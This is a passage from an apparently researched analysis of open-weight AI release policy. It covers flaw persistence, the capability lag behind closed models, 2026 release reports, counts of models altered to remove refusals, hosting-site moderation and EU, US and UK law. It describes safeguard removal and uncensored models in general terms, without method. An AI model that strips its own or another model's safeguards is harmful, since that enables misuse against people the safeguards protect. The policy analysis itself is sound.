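How much help an open-weight release adds for attackers depends on what counts as already available. They may be able to get the same help from a closed model, but its provider can repair the safeguard, as Anthropic did within three weeks for Claude Fable 5, or withdraw the model altogether. Help from an open-weight model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

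Small additions can also add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 60, and each new release beats the last by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet the seventh release passes 80. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

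As Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out, nobody can recall a published model, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later.

Suppose a flaw does the same amount of harm every week. If a provider finds and repairs it in a hosted model within three weeks, but people keep using a published copy for three years, or about 156 weeks, the published flaw does about 52 times as much harm. By this rough calculation, a developer willing to accept a 10 percent chance of such a flaw in a hosted model should release an open-weight one only if the chance is about 0.2 percent or less.

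Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion, without the numbers, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They want warning levels in pre-release tests to be lower for open-weight models, because published weights lack the hosted safeguards that can reduce some of the risk. They say nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

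They also expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle for people who only want to run a model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and runs on two desktop computers.

### How long the warning lasts

Closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates, including one from 2024 by the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to eight months.

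These figures differ partly because the measured lag depends on the test. An open-weight model can match an older closed one on school mathematics and still be worse at long programming projects. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice. Even by the longest estimate, governments and companies have only a year to prepare for an ability after it first appears in a closed model.

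A developer can use the interval before release to decide whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Muse Spark Open followed the launch of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that Meta wants to keep proprietary.

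### Release decisions in 2026

Developers increasingly explain in writing why they think a release is safe. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The reports that accompany individual releases vary in how much outsiders can check.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a Meta programming model's chemical and biological knowledge, from basic science to practical laboratory know-how. It judges that releasing the model openly was unlikely to add to the existing risk of a catastrophe.

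Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published the weights and a summary of results on the day of the announcement but promised the full evaluation report for later. If outsiders find a serious mistake in that report, Meta can't take back the weights.

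The American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, soon afterwards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Those figures are useful to a company choosing a model for its staff, but they describe Beam as published, so they are little help in predicting how an altered copy would behave. Reflection also tested for risks from biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and had outside firms test the model before release.

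### How many altered models there are

Once developers publish a model, other people can publish altered copies of it. Available counts of such copies range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, and they don't rise steadily over time.

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, counts over 6,000 models that people had altered with one method. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts models by their uploaders' labels.

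| Source | Date of count | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | 11,598 | Models without refusals, including compressed copies |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 | Models stripped of their safeguards |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies | Altered models, with copies counted separately |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered with one method |
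| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels |

Including compressed copies makes the largest visible difference, more than tripling 10a Labs' figure. Relying on labels causes errors in both directions, because an uploader can leave an altered model unlabelled or put a popular label on a model that still refuses.

Some models have no refusals to remove because their developers never trained them to refuse. The French company Mistral published Mistral-7B-v0.1 without any safety training, and it is the most downloaded model mentioned in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with over 19 million downloads.

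The drop from Casper's 7,000 to Stokel-Walker's 6,500 is therefore not evidence of a decline. Two counts that use the same definition are more informative. NPR's figure is over 6,000 models, up from about 600 of the same type in 2024.

### What the hosting site removes

Most of these models are on Hugging Face, which could make them harder to find by deleting them. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the site's content policy in May 2026 required uploaders, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that their material could be used to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror content. The policy allowed Hugging Face to remove content or suspend accounts, and allowed users to appeal. Hugging Face also reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes, with consent as "a core value".

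Such a policy is fairly easy to apply to a model built for one harmful purpose. An altered general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge, because the same file can help a novelist, a security tester or a criminal. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without guardrails remained.

Enforcement has also been patchy where the harm is clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that models for imitating real people, many of them clearly meant for sexual images, were still online more than a week after another outlet had reported them. In July 2026 the group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude images without the testers trying to bypass any safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake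 Nudes* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company says it removes models that break its rules, but reports of harmful uploads continue.

Deleting a model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and they can upload it elsewhere. One developer of software for altering models told NPR that he is working to keep it available if hosting sites take altered models down. Deletion can still reduce casual use, because people who build applications tend to choose whatever is convenient.

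Some people use altered models through a website instead of downloading them. SC Media describes a company that runs such a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The model has no refusals, but the company has a provider's usual powers, so Premise 4 doesn't hold for its customers. The company says it is working on preventing violence and offers customers an optional moderation layer, but it hadn't introduced robust identity checks when SC Media reported on it. The lack of control is the company's choice. Hosting the model also gives regulators a business they can inspect and fine, which they don't have when someone runs the same model at home.

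### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules for developers. Its AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Under Article 101, fines for breaking these rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

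The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active weight per token. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main phase, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. Later training counts too, so the true total is higher. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't prohibit them from publishing the weights.

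Calling a model open isn't enough for the exemption. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to Muse Spark Open. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't treat licences with such conditions as open-source, so the model probably wouldn't qualify, whatever its risks. The licence gives Meta some influence over large companies that serve the model, but hardly any over people who run it on their own computers.

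Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who publish altered models don't have those duties. The Act also doesn't cover purely personal use. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting sites to provide a way to report illegal content and to deal with the reports.

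In the United States, no federal statute in force by early October 2026 required developers to get permission or pass a test before publishing weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model and report critical safety incidents. It treats open and closed models alike. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. It also covers AI-generated images, but not the models that make them.

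Members of Congress have shown interest in altered models. In late April 2026, some House members attended a demonstration by NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican quoted by NPR, was frightened by how readily available the material was. A future law could restrict hosting sites and companies that sell access, but it would be much harder to apply to private copies. The government's order on Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could switch the model off.

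Britain has no general statute on releasing AI models, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it when they become aware of it. Users can also break the law with what they obtain from a model. For example, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include an answer saved from a local model. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to make child sexual abuse images.

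In all three places, most legal requirements apply to developers and businesses, while private users are mainly responsible for what they do with a model's output. Police can enforce these rules only after a user comes to their attention, because nobody monitors what a local model produces.

### Publishing and holding back

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from open-weight models, because the studies that retrained models or edited their internal state needed the weights, which providers rarely give their customers. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can use the weights to look for flaws and check a developer's claims. A ban on publishing capable models would therefore make it harder to test whether safeguards work.

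Open weights also help people who need to keep records private, such as the hospital's staff or network defenders who don't want to send details of their own weaknesses to another company. Tse and colleagues also mention benefits for places without reliable internet and for languages that large companies neglect.

An organisation with its own copy also doesn't depend on a provider's decisions. Everyone who used Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks because of a dispute that had nothing to do with most of them. A company running an open-weight model would have kept working. This independence also makes a dangerous model impossible to withdraw. Supporters and opponents of open weights therefore often describe the same property but disagree about how to value it.

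The argument for restriction starts from the fact that the possible victims of misuse have no say in whether a model is released. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers alone decide whether to publish, with no shared standards to guide them. Developers also have a reason to publish, because a release brings them customers and reputation. In OpenAI's study, for example, the company that wanted to publish the model also set the thresholds and kept them private.

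*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may open a model further only after a rigorous risk assessment. This would not affect most open-weight models, because few are near the frontier. It would probably also detect dangerous knowledge more reliably than refusal tests do, if the assessors test altered versions of the model.

Developers in other countries might not follow such a system. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that when Meta released a smaller open-weight model in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg complained of American restrictions that benefit "foreign labs". He has a commercial interest in the matter, but a user in Ohio can download a model from China as easily as one from California. A national rule would reduce what that country's own developers release. Keeping a capability out of circulation altogether would require every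 developer able to build it to hold back, including those in countries without the rule.
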